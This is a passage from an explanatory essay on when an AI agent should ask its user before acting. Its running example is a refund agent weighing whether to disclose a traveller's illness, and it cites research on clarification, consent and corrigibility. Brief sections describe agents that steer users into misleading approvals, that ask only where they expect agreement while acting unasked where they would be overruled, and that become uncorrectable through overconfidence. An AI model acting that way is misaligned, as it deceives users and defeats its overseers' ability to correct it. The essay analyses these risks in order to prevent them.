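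Often the agent can change how it pursues the goal until the doubt disappears. Here it could write that the family's kitchen flooded, which is true and misleads nobody. If it can't remove the doubt, it can pass the decision to someone better placed to make it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this is worthwhile when the expected loss from the model's decision exceeds the expected loss from the expert's decision plus the cost of consulting the expert. A lawyer's fee is justified when a hospital is unsure whether it may share patient records, but not when a $600 refund is at stake, so in that case the agent should drop the doubtful message.

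### Too many questions, and nobody to answer them

Comparing the cost of a question with the expected loss from acting without asking rules out most trivial questions. If an overly formal greeting would bother the traveller only as much as losing $1, a question about it that costs $5 is never worth asking.

But twenty questions at $5 each cost her $100, even if each is worth asking on its own, and someone who receives twenty requests may start approving them unread. Suppose she approves half the requests she would have refused if she had read them. At q = 32 per cent, asking about the illness is then worth about −$2, slightly less than not mentioning it. The agent should therefore save its questions for serious matters, group them and remember the answers. She could answer once for all companies whether it may mention her health, although a blanket permission is weaker than one for a specific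 disclosure, for the reasons DeMott and Tan give.

The right number of questions also depends on how busy the user is. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes assistants trained to take account of a numerical penalty for asking, which is given in their instructions. A user could set a high penalty during meetings and a low one in the evening.

When she is asleep, the agent cannot get an answer from her in time. Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler. If the user did not reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, after a wait that depended on how likely the user was to want its help. It was also meant to do less but do it correctly, so if it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. The refund agent can likewise argue from the airline's rules overnight and ask about her illness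 in the morning.

If the airline will accept no more evidence after midnight, the agent has to choose between revealing the illness and leaving it out. At q = 32 per cent, it should leave it out. At q = 15 per cent, revealing the illness is worth $54 on average, so the calculation favours revealing it. But $54 is a small margin for an act nobody can undo, and a small error in q would erase it. Leaving the illness out still gives her an even chance of the $600.

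### When a yes is not consent

If the agent asked, "Shall I add some supporting details to strengthen your claim?", the traveller would probably say yes without realising that the details were her diagnosis. If half the people who would object say yes to a question this vague, asking is again worth about −$2. The agent has to name the illness when it asks, along with the other material facts that valid consent requires.

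Developers might unintentionally train an agent to ask misleading questions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that rewarding an assistant for responses that people approve of can end up rewarding it for fooling them. A company that rewarded its agent for every permission the agent obtained would have the same problem. Assistance games remove this incentive in principle, because the assistant's reward depends on what the person wants. In practice, a designer still has to find out what the person wants, and may end up relying on people's approval to do so.

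Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an agent could ask for guidance where it expects agreement and act without asking where it expects to be overruled. Counting the agent's questions will not expose this kind of manipulation, so an auditor would need to examine the decisions it made without asking, as well as the wording of its questions.

### When the agent is too sure

A poor estimate of q can lead the procedure to the wrong decision. An agent that estimates q at 0.3 per cent when the true value is 32 per cent will reveal the illness. It expects this to gain the traveller $236, but on average she loses $157.

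Overconfidence can also make an agent impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. For the shape she wants, her next block has to go on the side, while for the other it could equally well go on the side or on top. A robot that starts out 70 per cent sure of the wrong shape sees her put the block on the side and is still 54 per cent sure of the wrong shape, so it completes that one. Once its initial confidence in the wrong shape exceeds two thirds, nothing she does with her block can stop it. A robot that considered that she might have chosen the side to tell it something would build the right shape.

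Language models do not yet measure their own uncertainty well enough to decide reliably when to ask. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three OpenAI models in a task where they had to work out which piece their partner meant. All three asked more often when they reported more uncertainty, but their reported uncertainty predicted their mistakes too weakly to be a reliable trigger for questions. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, asked in 8.8 per cent of text turns, compared with 23.8 per cent for GPT-5.

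The agent may also underestimate the loss. If the traveller could lose her job because her employer learned of the illness, the loss might be $50,000 instead of $1,000. Revealing the illness unasked would then be a bad bet even if q were only 0.5 per cent.

A designer can avoid relying on either estimate by requiring the agent to ask before it discloses any health information. If the traveller is awake and reads the question properly, this rule costs her at most $5 more than an agent that predicted her answer perfectly.
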